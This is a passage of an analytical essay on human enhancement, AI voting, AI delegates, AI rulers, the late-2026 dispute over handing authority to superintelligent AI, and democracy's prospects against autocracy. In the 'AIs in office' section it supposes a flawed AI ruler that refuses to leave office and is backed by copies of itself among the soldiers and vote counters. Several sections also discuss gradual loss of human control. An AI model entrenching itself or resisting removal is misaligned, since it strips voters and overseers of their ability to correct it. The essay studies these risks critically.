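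Protecting people from themselves is also an odd reason to take away their vote, because a bad vote mostly harms others. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only have to notice that things are going badly. If so, voting gets harder more slowly than investing does. An unenhanced voter could still tell that her rent had doubled, though perhaps not whether the government was to blame.

Unenhanced people might keep the vote but still lose their influence. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that democracies are already too complex for some cognitively disabled adults to take part in effectively. He suggests that, by the same reasoning, greatly enhanced people might have the right to introduce political arrangements too complex for everyone else.

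### Greater ability or higher status

Enhanced people might also claim that they matter more morally and that their needs should come first. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted in 2009 that any enhancement could make this true. In his view, everyone who can act on reasons and be accountable to others is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. Improving someone's reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status".

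Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replies that there may be more than one threshold for moral status. A language school's intermediate class includes students with a wide range of Spanish, but the school also has an advanced class. Similarly, all of today's adults could have equal status even if beings with much greater abilities would have a higher one. Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what a higher status would require. Agar expects this, because if the requirement were a form of reasoning, anyone who understood it could already do it, at least haltingly. He suggests deferring to sincere enhanced beings on the question, much as weaker mathematicians defer to stronger ones. He also thinks it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, since their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody has a duty to create them.

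The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because enhanced people would gain a great deal from persuading others that they were superior, while mathematicians gain nothing from persuading people that 0.999 recurring equals 1. Aristocrats sincerely believed in their own superiority for centuries. Enhanced people's claim to superiority would be a poor basis for a constitution, because only they could check it and they would benefit if others accepted it.

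But even if Buchanan is right, equal moral status does not guarantee anyone a vote. Most people think children have the same moral status as adults, yet no democracy lets seven-year-olds vote. Enhanced humans could accept that everyone matters equally and still say that ordinary adults are not fit to govern.

### Shared human nature

Fukuyama, who had argued that equal citizenship satisfies the desire for recognition, came to see biotechnology as a threat to equal citizenship. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he wrote that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence that outweighs differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence. His 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future* calls this essence "Factor X". According to a review in The Christian Century, it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. A PopMatters review, *Our Post-Human Future*,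 quotes his question about what would happen to political rights if we could "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". The image comes from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1826 that people are not born that way. In a talk about the book, also titled *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama recommended steering technology towards therapy and away from redesigning humans.

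Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied that if the human essence means something broad, such as the capacity for moral agency, enhancement need not destroy it. This seems logically right, since a person who can reason, choose and love does not lose Factor X because someone else reasons better. Fukuyama's argument is more persuasive as a prediction about what people will believe. He points out that the most serious political fights in American history were over who counted as fully human, and that women and black people did not count in 1776. They were excluded even though they had every part of Factor X.

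### Rule by the more competent

Wikler's enhanced majority would restrict other people for their own good, whereas the philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) for limiting the power of ignorant voters because they harm everyone else. He thinks citizens can reasonably object to an incompetent electorate, just as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. Rule by the knowledgeable, which he calls "epistocracy", could involve a test for voters, extra votes for those who pass, or an expert council that can veto laws but not make them. In another version, everyone votes and takes a quiz on basic facts, and statisticians estimate how the same public would have voted if it had known the answers. Brennan favours epistocracy only if it works better than democracy, and suggests trying it on a small scale first.

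David Estlund had already made an influential objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more about governing than others, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it. Estlund argues that power over others needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An educated group may also have unidentified biases that could do more harm than its knowledge does good. The history of voting tests supports his caution. Until the 1960s, Southern American states used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting, and local officials decided who passed.

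The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that the many are likely to govern better than the few because they think in more varied ways. Her argument depends partly on Hong and Page's theorem about diverse teams, and a large gap in ability would weaken it. If 11 enhanced voters were each right 95% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time, more often than that of the earlier electorate of 1,001 people who are each right 55% of the time. The most accurate way to combine independent votes is to weight each by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. An enhanced vote would then count for about 15 ordinary ones. Ordinary votes would add only a little, unless the enhanced voters had all received the same treatment and shared the same blind spots.

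Estlund's objection that expertise gives nobody the right to rule applies however large the gap in expertise is. Accurate predictions also do not settle disagreements between people who want different things. Enhanced people who hardly ever fell ill might perfectly predict the effects of closing half the hospitals and still vote to close them. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make them better rulers, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that biomedical enhancements improve specific capacities rather than whole persons, and most involve trade-offs.

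Voters can already put able people in office and remove them if the results are bad. A large gap in ability is therefore a better argument for electing enhanced politicians than for taking the vote away from everyone else. The gap might even make being able to remove politicians more important, since ordinary citizens could no longer check their rulers' reasoning and would have to judge them by results.

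### Making voters more moral

One might try to improve voters instead of restricting them. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved in small groups whose members could do little harm to anyone far away. People still care most about those close to them and about the near future. But technology now lets a few people kill millions, and lets billions of people change the climate together. Persson and Savulescu think liberal democracies are poorly equipped to handle these dangers, because they protect the privacy of would-be attackers and because politicians lose votes by asking for sacrifices for foreigners or future generations. They conclude that moral education may not be enough and researchers should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

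*Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, compares enhancement with education, which many people value partly because it prepares citizens to take part in democracy. Some treatments might similarly make people more tolerant, less prejudiced and more willing to talk to opponents.

Persson and Savulescu worry about climate change and mass murder, which would require very different programmes of moral enhancement. A majority of more altruistic voters would be enough to pass a climate law. But suppose one person in a million would use a cheap weapon to kill millions. That is about 8,000 people worldwide, and treating a random 99% of humanity would still leave 80. Such people would also be among the most likely to refuse treatment. Preventing mass murder would therefore require moral enhancement to be almost universal, and probably compulsory. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu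 said there would be strong reasons to make it compulsory if it were ever safe.

The philosopher John Harris objects that being good requires the freedom to do wrong. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu answer that making people kinder need not make them less free, since people who are kind by nature also find cruelty difficult and nobody thinks them unfree. This is a good answer for someone who chooses to take a mild treatment, but it is much less convincing for a machine that overrides decisions.

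A treatment meant to improve people's morals leaves open who decides what counts as moral. The people choosing it would have the same flawed morals it was meant to correct, and a government could easily mistake obedience for virtue. Voters can remove a government that raises taxes too far, but a government that altered its citizens' characters would change the voters themselves, and they might no longer want to correct its mistakes. An autocrat might find a safe, cheap drug that made people docile more useful than surveillance cameras.

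### Who gets enhanced

Equal citizenship may not be safe even if everyone could have the same enhancement. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose views Bostrom and Savulescu summarise, worries that some of the effort would be wasted on positional goods, such as height, which benefit people only if others lack them. But many enhancements would be useful even if everyone had them. A bigger problem is timing. If a technique works only on embryos, everyone already born stays unenhanced. They would be the majority at first, but decades later they would be a small and elderly minority, the group least able to manage in the earlier example.

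If only the rich were enhanced, they would become the kind of elite that Jefferson and colleagues consider, which is very good at politics and uses that skill for its own benefit. This elite would be too small to win elections by itself, but it could draft the laws, lead the parties and make public life harder for others to follow. Douglas adds that ordinary people might have to enhance themselves just to keep up. But he also reports Buchanan's argument that enhanced people would be more productive, which would benefit the unenhanced too, for instance through lower prices and faster scientific progress. Governments could subsidise enhancement for everyone or offer it first to the worst off, but unenhanced voters would have to demand this while they still had enough influence to get it.

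A single country might also move ahead of the others. Singer points out that a ban would do little if couples could travel abroad for treatment, and that countries with bans might fall behind economically. An autocracy could force its people to take part in enhancement, but even fairly mild policies of this kind can be unpopular. In 1984 Singapore's government, which wanted university graduates to have more children, gave some graduate mothers priority in choosing schools. It dropped the scheme the following year, after the ruling party lost considerable support in an election.

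Rulers who enhanced themselves would have a strong reason to forbid enhancement to everyone else. Better memory and planning would help them outwit rivals, but they would still need soldiers and officials unless machines did that work. A much longer life might help them more, because it would postpone the question of who succeeds them.

### What the technology can do

The techniques available in 2025 could not produce anything like the gap that Wikler imagined. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose one with a favourable genetic score. In 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began selling embryo comparisons that included predicted intelligence, for about $6,000. Suppose that a score accounts for 10% of the variation in intelligence tests, which have a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos,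 compared with choosing at random, is then

1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2) ≈ 5 points.

The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the 10% is halved because siblings vary genetically only about half as much as the general population. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that another company, Heliospect Genomics, had told potential customers to expect a gain of a little over six points. Even choosing among a thousand embryos would raise the gain only to about 11 points. Doctors generally diagnose intellectual disability only in people who score below about 70, so Wikler's gap would be at least 30 points.

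Gene editing could in principle go further, because it is not limited to variants the parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, and in 2025 an American company, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study editing to prevent hereditary disease. Raising intelligence this way would be much harder than preventing most such diseases, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

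Brain implants could spread faster because they work in adults, but so far they mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Neuralink said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its implant, which lets them control a computer by thought. Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported that a system using implants could turn sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying into text, with up to 74% accuracy. This could greatly help someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person can type more accurately than that.

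Rich parents can use embryo selection to buy a small and uncertain advantage for their children, and a government could subsidise it for everyone. A ruler cannot use it to make himself cleverer. AI may speed up research on implants, drugs and gene editing, but children will still take as long to grow up. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 will not be old enough to vote in most countries until about 2045. A large gap in ability is likely to open between humans and AIs well before one opens among humans.

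## AIs as voters, delegates and rulers

AIs could take part in government by voting in their own right, by voting on citizens' behalf, or by holding office. Lack of knowledge is no longer a good reason to deny AIs a vote, since the leading models would easily pass the quizzes that Brennan proposes for human voters. The harder problem is that anyone with enough computers can make more AIs, and so more voters.

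### Buying an election

A human voter takes about 18 years to raise, and parents have little control over how their children will vote. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2021 chapter "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" discusses what might happen when minds can multiply much faster than that. Goldstein and Salib see two dangers in giving every AI a vote. AIs could soon outnumber humans, and people could produce AIs that shared their political preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power would win.

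Suppose 100 million humans vote, a candidate trails by 48% to 52%, and running an AI for long enough to register and vote costs $10. Her backers could close the gap with about 4 million AIs, for $40 million, or outvote every human voter for about $1 billion. For comparison, candidates, parties and their supporters spent around $15 billion on the 2024 American federal elections. If both sides paid for AI voters, one for 400 million and the other for 200 million, the first would win even if every human voted against it.

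Even if officials counted all these votes honestly, the country would no longer be a democracy, because its people could not vote their rulers out. A leader's winning coalition would be the owners of data centres. Human voters could not repeal the arrangement, because they would be a minority of the electorate.

### Caps, copying limits and entrenched rights

One remedy Goldstein and Salib suggest is to deny the vote to AIs that merely do the bidding of a particular person, since their votes would duplicate that person's. This would exclude nearly all of today's AIs, which work for their users, and leave human democracy as it is. But a rich buyer could get around the rule by training a million AIs that sincerely cared about low taxes and took orders from nobody. Officials would then have to decide whether these opinions were really the AIs' own, even though an AI's opinions always come from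 somebody's training. The rule therefore works best if the state presumes that an AI has no vote unless someone can show otherwise.

A second remedy limits AIs to a fixed share of the total vote, however many of them there are. Goldstein and Salib compare this with the United States Senate, where small states have as many seats as large ones. If AIs have a share *s* of all votes in a two-candidate race and a buyer controls a share *k* of the AI votes, the buyer's candidate wins with any share of the human vote above (½ − *sk*)/(1 − *s*).

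| AIs' share of all votes | Human support needed if the buyer controls 60% of AI votes | Human support needed if he controls 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.5% | 47.9% |
| 20% | 47.5% | 40% |
| One third | 45% | 30% |
| Half | 40% | 10% |

With a 5% cap on AI votes, a buyer could still swing close elections, but a clear human majority would prevail. With a cap of one third, a candidate whom nearly 70% of humans rejected could win. A cap also would not stop a buyer from outvoting the other AIs, so any AIs with real interests of their own would lose their influence first.

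The state could instead limit the copying of AIs, or require that every new AI receive randomly varied political views. Random variation would make buying votes almost pointless. If each of 4 million new AIs were equally likely to support either candidate, they would typically shift the result by only about 2,000 votes. But someone has to design the lottery, and with 100 million AIs, even a bias of 50.5% to 49.5% would give one side a lead of about a million votes. Goldstein and Salib also mention installing basic liberal values in every new AI. This raises the same difficulty as moral enhancement, because the government would be shaping the voters who are supposed to judge it.

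Limits on copying would be hard to enforce on private computers and could hold back the economy, since firms would want millions of copies for ordinary work. Dividing one vote among an AI and its copies would be less disruptive. If an AI made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so it could copy itself freely without gaining political power. Buyers would then try to pass off copies as newly trained AIs, and inspectors would need access to training records to catch them.

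The last remedy is to stop ordinary majorities from removing certain rights, as the American Bill of Rights does. A constitution could guarantee humans a majority of votes, for example, or protect their property and freedom of speech even if AIs outvoted them. Goldstein and Salib think many of the other rules would need this protection too. Drawing on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, they argue that everyone should prefer rules against buying votes if competing to buy them would be costly and nobody knew who would win. A company that already owned most of the computing power would have little reason to agree, so a country would have to adopt the rules early, while the outcome was still uncertain.

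It would be much easier for voters to add AIs to the electorate later than to remove them. Suppose AIs have 20% of the vote and all oppose losing it. Removing them by simple majority would take more than 62.5% of human votes. If the constitution required two thirds of all votes, it would take about 83%. This is a strong reason to wait, but if some AIs turn out to have well-being that matters morally, a country that gave them no say would resemble the democracies that once excluded women. Goldstein and Salib leave the choice among remedies open partly because nobody yet knows whether AIs have such well-being.

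### Delegates that vote for their owners

An AI could affect elections without having a vote. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed replacing politicians with software agents that would each learn one citizen's views and vote on laws for that person. In a more ambitious version, the delegate votes as its owner would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to study bills and negotiate with other people's delegates. The owner can overrule it.

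AI delegates could fix a weakness of direct democracy by reading every measure in full. Californians vote on many proposed laws, and few have time to read them all, so campaigners can hide a costly favour to themselves in a measure with an attractive name. Each citizen would have exactly one delegate, so copying it would bring no extra votes. Delegates would also make it harder for elected politicians to ignore the people who chose them.

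Small errors could still decide laws if many delegates shared them. Suppose 52% of citizens would support a bill after studying it. If every delegate has a 10% chance of misjudging its owner's view, and these mistakes are independent, the bill still passes with about 51.6%. But if delegates from one popular supplier share a slight bias, so that 5% of supporters' delegates wrongly vote against the bill while no opponent's delegate errs, it fails with 49.4%, and neither side would notice anything odd about such a close result.

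It is also unclear what a person would think if she were better informed. She might read the best case for a new prison and support it, or meet former prisoners and oppose it. The delegate has to choose which information counts and in what order she would receive it. If she then objects to its vote, it can always reply that she would agree if she knew more. She must therefore always be able to overrule it, even when she is wrong.

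Citizens who left politics to AI delegates would probably stop arguing about politics with one another. The delegates might exchange better arguments than their owners did, but the owners would not hear them. A delegate trained on its owner's old opinions could therefore keep voting for views that the owner would have given up after arguing with someone. People may also find it harder to accept losing a vote if they have never heard the winners explain their reasons. Two neighbours could learn that their delegates had traded a school for a bridge without either neighbour knowing what the other wanted.

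Delegates would also endanger the secret ballot. Secrecy protects voters from bribes and threats because they cannot prove how they voted. A delegate holds a detailed record of its owner's politics, and an employer or a dictator could demand to see it. A delegate that ran only on its owner's device and could not reveal its votes would be safer, though harder for anyone else to check for bias.

A system in which AI delegates vote for citizens would still be a democracy if citizens could read their delegate's reasons, overrule it and change supplier. Citizens could return to the old system only if they stayed in the habit of deciding for themselves, so each might have to decide one vote in every fifty without help. Officials could compare these answers with the delegates' predictions, and 10,000 such answers on one bill would measure its true support to within about one percentage point. Delegates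 could also present opposing arguments to their owners before voting, which would make them more like the AI mediators already described. They would then save people less time, but spending time on politics helps people stay able to judge it.

### AIs in office

The case for letting AIs govern starts from the modest view that governments exist to provide services, such as public order and help for the poor, so that people can pursue their own goals. People are happy to let machines take over other services once the machines do them better, and the argument treats governing as another such service, since a president is supposed to be a public servant. Defenders of a handover distinguish it from the view that AIs should replace humans whether or not humans benefit.

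Defenders of AI rulers ask voters to imagine a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. The AI is more competent than its human rivals, never lies, wants nothing for itself and agrees with the voter on more issues than anyone else. It knows when to follow public opinion and when to use its own judgement. Defenders argue that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama evidently did not need a president who looked like them, so they should not need a human one either. They also point out that human politicians have done great damage and may do worse if AI gives them more effective propaganda. They add that a country that armed AIs loyal to democratic rules would already be relying ultimately on machines' values.

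In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović reaches a more radical conclusion, that people should use AI to move peacefully and with broad support from democracy to a mixed system in which different bodies make different kinds of decisions. He argues that equal worth does not require equal political roles, using children as one example, and points out that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a drug. But drug regulators work under laws that elected politicians can change, and voters can punish those politicians if the regulators fail. The example therefore supports giving experts limited powers within a democracy, but not giving power to experts whom nobody can dismiss.

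The objection from consent depends on how an AI comes to power. Estlund argues that expertise gives nobody the right to rule. This argument applies to an AI that takes office because it is wise, but it is much weaker against one that wins a free election for a four-year term. That country would still be a democracy by the definition used here, because its citizens chose their ruler and could choose another. But an election cannot give permanent consent, because people who were children or not yet born at the time had no say.

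Being able to remove a ruler matters most when nobody can be sure of its values. Suppose an ordinary human government produces 50 units of benefit per term. An AI has a 90% chance of producing 90 units per term and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it do 500 units of damage per term. If nobody can remove the AI, its expected benefit is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500, or 31 units per term, which is worse than human government. If voters can replace a flawed AI with a human government after one term, the expected benefit over 25 terms rises to about 84 units per term, which makes the AI the better choice.

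The calculation assumes that voters would notice the flaw and that the AI would then leave office, but a flawed AI would be the least likely to leave. If the soldiers, officials and vote counters were copies of the president, the president might not even need to persuade them to keep it in office. Having an AI president would therefore be safest in a state where humans still held many other positions. But a major attraction of AI government is that it could be more efficient, so voters would face pressure to remove those humans too.

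Defenders reply that people should not assume an AI must have a fatal flaw, because machines often exceed the best human work, for example by cutting far straighter lines. They also note that voters elect human candidates even though they hide their motives. Both points are fair, but a carpenter can check a line with a ruler, while no comparable test exists for an AI's values. Human politicians also differ from one another, so a flaw in one rarely appears in the whole civil service at once, and even those who refuse to retire eventually die. The thought experiment shows that a voter who knew an AI was better in every respect would have little reason to reject it, but it doesn't explain how she could know that.

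People might also lose the ability to govern themselves. A reply in the discussion of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people could take power back only if human institutions survived, and that even this would probably not be enough because skills decay. If ministers and senior officials have 30-year careers and a country stops training new ones, only a third of those with experience are left after 20 years and none after 30. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters who lacked that understanding might keep the legal right to dismiss an AI government but not dare to use it.

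A cautious country could limit AI officials to fixed terms and require a human government after each one, or have humans permanently run some regions and ministries. It would lose some efficiency, but people would stay practised at governing, as pilots stay practised at flying when airlines make them turn off the autopilot. Voters could also compare the results of AI and human government, which would give them better evidence than candidates' promises.

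### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies quarreled publicly over these questions in November 2026. On the 25th, the news site Axios published Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, the article reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AIs far more capable than any human. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

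Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He thought the industry would have to leave its "default path" to avoid that. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang did not say Meta would slow down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". He said that asking people to give up all control over the future to get a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

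Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on AI debate, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro reported in *Newsweek* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that people have defended autocracy for millennia as faster and more decisive, and that the case against it "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products.

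Much of Mills's report is compatible with Amodei's reply, because Mills described what some employees believe, while Amodei described his own position. But the report also attributes a view to Amodei, based on earlier remarks. In February he told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, though Mills notes he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. The Straits Times observes that his reply did not address such remarks. Mills also mentions an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, the slide dates from 2023 and the words were not Amodei's.

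Amodei's main defence is to distinguish an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The February remark describes an AI completing a task. But some tasks involve governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using values derived from humans. Deciding who gets what is one of a government's main jobs, so an AI with that task would hold political power whatever it was called. A useful test of whether a task involves governing is whether the people affected disagree about its aim. Nearly everyone wants a car to avoid pedestrians, but citizens often disagree about who deserves a larger income.

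People can also hand control to AIs one task at a time, without anyone voting for it. Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies long-term futures, calls the unspoken expectation that this will happen the "silent consensus". In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, he imagines a company whose AIs do almost everything better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners let the AIs run it, and competitors have to do the same. If this happened throughout the economy, humans would lose control of the economy without having made a general decision to give it up. Voters can reject an AI that runs for president, but they would have no similar chance to reject a handover made through many separate business decisions.

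Ball considers this outcome outrageous. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture behind his essay, reports that his remedies include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Such measures could keep humans in charge while leaving most of them with less power than before. They would make it easier for those few people, or the government that supervised them, to seize power.

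The blogger thezvi argues that companies can avoid handing control to superintelligent AI only by not building it, because every plan for keeping control is either worse or unstable. He also reports the more hopeful view of the researcher Boaz Barak, who thinks people could stay in control by using trusted AIs to monitor the others, but does not expect this to work on the current path. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* adds the objection that nobody voted to develop such systems, so a democratic process that begins after companies have built them has skipped the most important decision.

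### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as human soldiers and officials can, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether the power remains accountable and whether the person is acting openly. Helping anyone take extreme and illegitimate control of society is one of a few things Claude must never do, however persuasive the argument.

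Claude's constitution also limits how Claude may act on its disagreements. Claude can decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to resist correction. According to the constitution, Anthropic expects to give AIs more freedom to act as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back a much larger step, and wants to avoid doing so for now where possible. This agrees with Amodei's public position on the present but leaves the more distant future open.

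OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document is founded on faithfulness to what people intend, and that its five values include human agency, which means helping people make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version also explicitly tells models to support human oversight and correction. The document's most basic commitments already said that humanity should control how people use and shape AI, and that OpenAI would not let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these commitments unchanged.

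Anthropic and OpenAI rely on different safeguards. Anthropic wants its model to recognise and refuse illegitimate orders, which leaves some political judgement to the AI. A model that wrongly judged an elected government illegitimate could obstruct it. OpenAI relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules override developers' instructions, and developers' instructions override users' instructions. This leaves less to the model's judgement but more to the people who write the top-level rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the new document, and training can fail at any company.

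Voters cannot amend either document. Anthropic once gathered suggestions for Claude's principles from about 1,000 Americans, but the company decided what to do with them. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei suggesting that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution, though not yet, because legislatures are so slow. He has also proposed that several elected governments oversee the technology together, since a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. Until something like that exists, the companies can rewrite their rules or train new models without those rules. A legislature could make some of the rules binding and let independent inspectors test whether models follow them, but it would have to act while officials and courts could still enforce a law against the companies whose AIs they rely on.

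## Rivalry between states and the possibility of permanent rule

A legislature that restrains its own AI companies has to consider what companies in other countries are doing. Competition between states has also tended to spread political systems that make a state richer or stronger. If democracy gives states such an advantage, it can spread even among rulers who dislike it.

### Growth, innovation and war

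A strong state can impose its system on others, as the United States and its allies did in West Germany and Japan after 1945. More often, other countries copy a system that seems to work, or the rulers of a failing one lose faith in it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that governments have made almost no open attempts at large conquests in nearly 50 years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a reason not to rely on that trend.

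*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that democracy makes countries richer. It covers 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Countries tend to democratise after a slump, and a careless comparison can confuse the effects of the slump with those of democracy, so the researchers compared countries with similar recent economic histories. A second method gave more weight to autocracies that had looked likely to democratise but did not. A third used only changes that came in regional waves, which one country's economy is unlikely to have caused. All three methods gave similar answers. After 25 years, a new democracy was 20% to 25% richer per head than it would otherwise have been, or an extra 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points of growth a year. New democracies also seemed to invest more,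 reform their economies, improve schools and health care, and suffer less unrest, although the evidence on these causes is weaker.

Later studies suggest that democracy's economic advantage is smaller. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average of about 10%. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, separated full autocracies from hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. Hybrid regimes were about 20% poorer than both democracies and autocracies. Some of democracy's apparent benefit may therefore come from not being a hybrid regime. If so, economic rivalry eliminates hybrid regimes more than autocracies, which would help explain why countries cluster at the two ends of the scale. The process is slow, since hybrid regimes lasted almost 15 years on average, compared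 with about 17 for autocracies and 23 for democracies.

Foreign policy may explain some of the rest. According to a Cato Institute analysis, democracy did cause growth in this period, but it did so because powerful democracies favoured other democracies. The effect was weakest during the Cold War, when Western governments less often cited democracy as a reason for sanctions. *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review by Stanford's Democracy Action Lab, concludes that democracies generally have no built-in economic advantage but grow more steadily.

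Even if a democracy produced 20% more per head than an autocratic rival, that advantage would not decide many contests between states. An autocracy with four times as many people would still have an economy more than three times as large.

The evidence on innovation is mixed. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less innovative, and two other studies that found no such link. Democracies have a better record in war than autocracies, but researchers disagree about why. Their soldiers may have been more skilled, their weapons better, and relations between their politicians and generals healthier. They may also have chosen their wars more carefully, because opponents can criticise a war before it begins and voters can punish a leader who loses one. That would make them win more often even if they fought no better. There have also been few large wars to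 learn from, and in the largest, the Second World War, the democracies won in alliance with Stalin's Soviet Union.

### What automation would take away

Von Knebel argues that automation could remove each of these advantages. If AI does the research, a country no longer needs a large educated population to innovate. Automated weapons do not need motivated soldiers, and autocracies may have fewer scruples about using them. He thinks democracy's lead in handling information is the advantage most likely to vanish. He also thinks the most stable autocracies might resemble today's Gulf states, whose rulers provide enough services to keep people reasonably content.

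Some of democracy's advantages look harder for AI to replace. If machines did the work, schooling and health care would contribute less to growth, but investment and economic reform might contribute more. A dictator with excellent AI can still block a new company that threatens his friends. Data centres cost billions and cannot be moved, so investors also have good reason to prefer countries where courts can stop the government from seizing them. Leaders' caution about war depends on criticism and elections, which do not require human soldiers. But machines might still weaken that caution, because voters who lose no relatives in a war have less reason to punish whoever started it.

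If democracies' growth advantage came from powerful democracies favouring one another, those countries could continue to do so after automation, for instance by sharing chips and AI models among themselves. This favouritism would help only while they stayed powerful, so democracy's prospects elsewhere would depend heavily on who led in AI.

Veitch expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Their enemies can use AI agents to cause trouble across borders, and secret police cannot frighten these agents into confessing. Automation would also leave these states with many redundant and unhappy citizens. But unhappy citizens are less of a threat to a ruler if the police are machines.

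Von Knebel seems right about the direction of change, but the advantages he expects to vanish were modest or uncertain to begin with. Rivalry may have done more for freedom by ending the most oppressive regimes sooner.

### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

Hitler's regime lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, as did China after Mao died. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) considered whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world has been lucky. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it. But if freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Caplan thinks this happened to Soviet party members,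 who could see that people in the West were richer and happier.

North Korea shows that a regime can sometimes escape the dilemma. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, despite having a far richer South Korea next door. It kept power by isolating its people from the outside world and accepting poverty, and it now has nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might take advantage of the country's weakness. Few large countries would accept the same isolation and poverty, but AI might make isolation less damaging, since a ruler could copy foreign technology without sending students abroad.

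Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours quotes his estimates that the chance falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These figures are guesses, but they imply that he gave a single world state at most about a 20% chance, because 25% of 20% is 5%. In Econlib (2008) he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other global catastrophes could bring about lasting totalitarianism.

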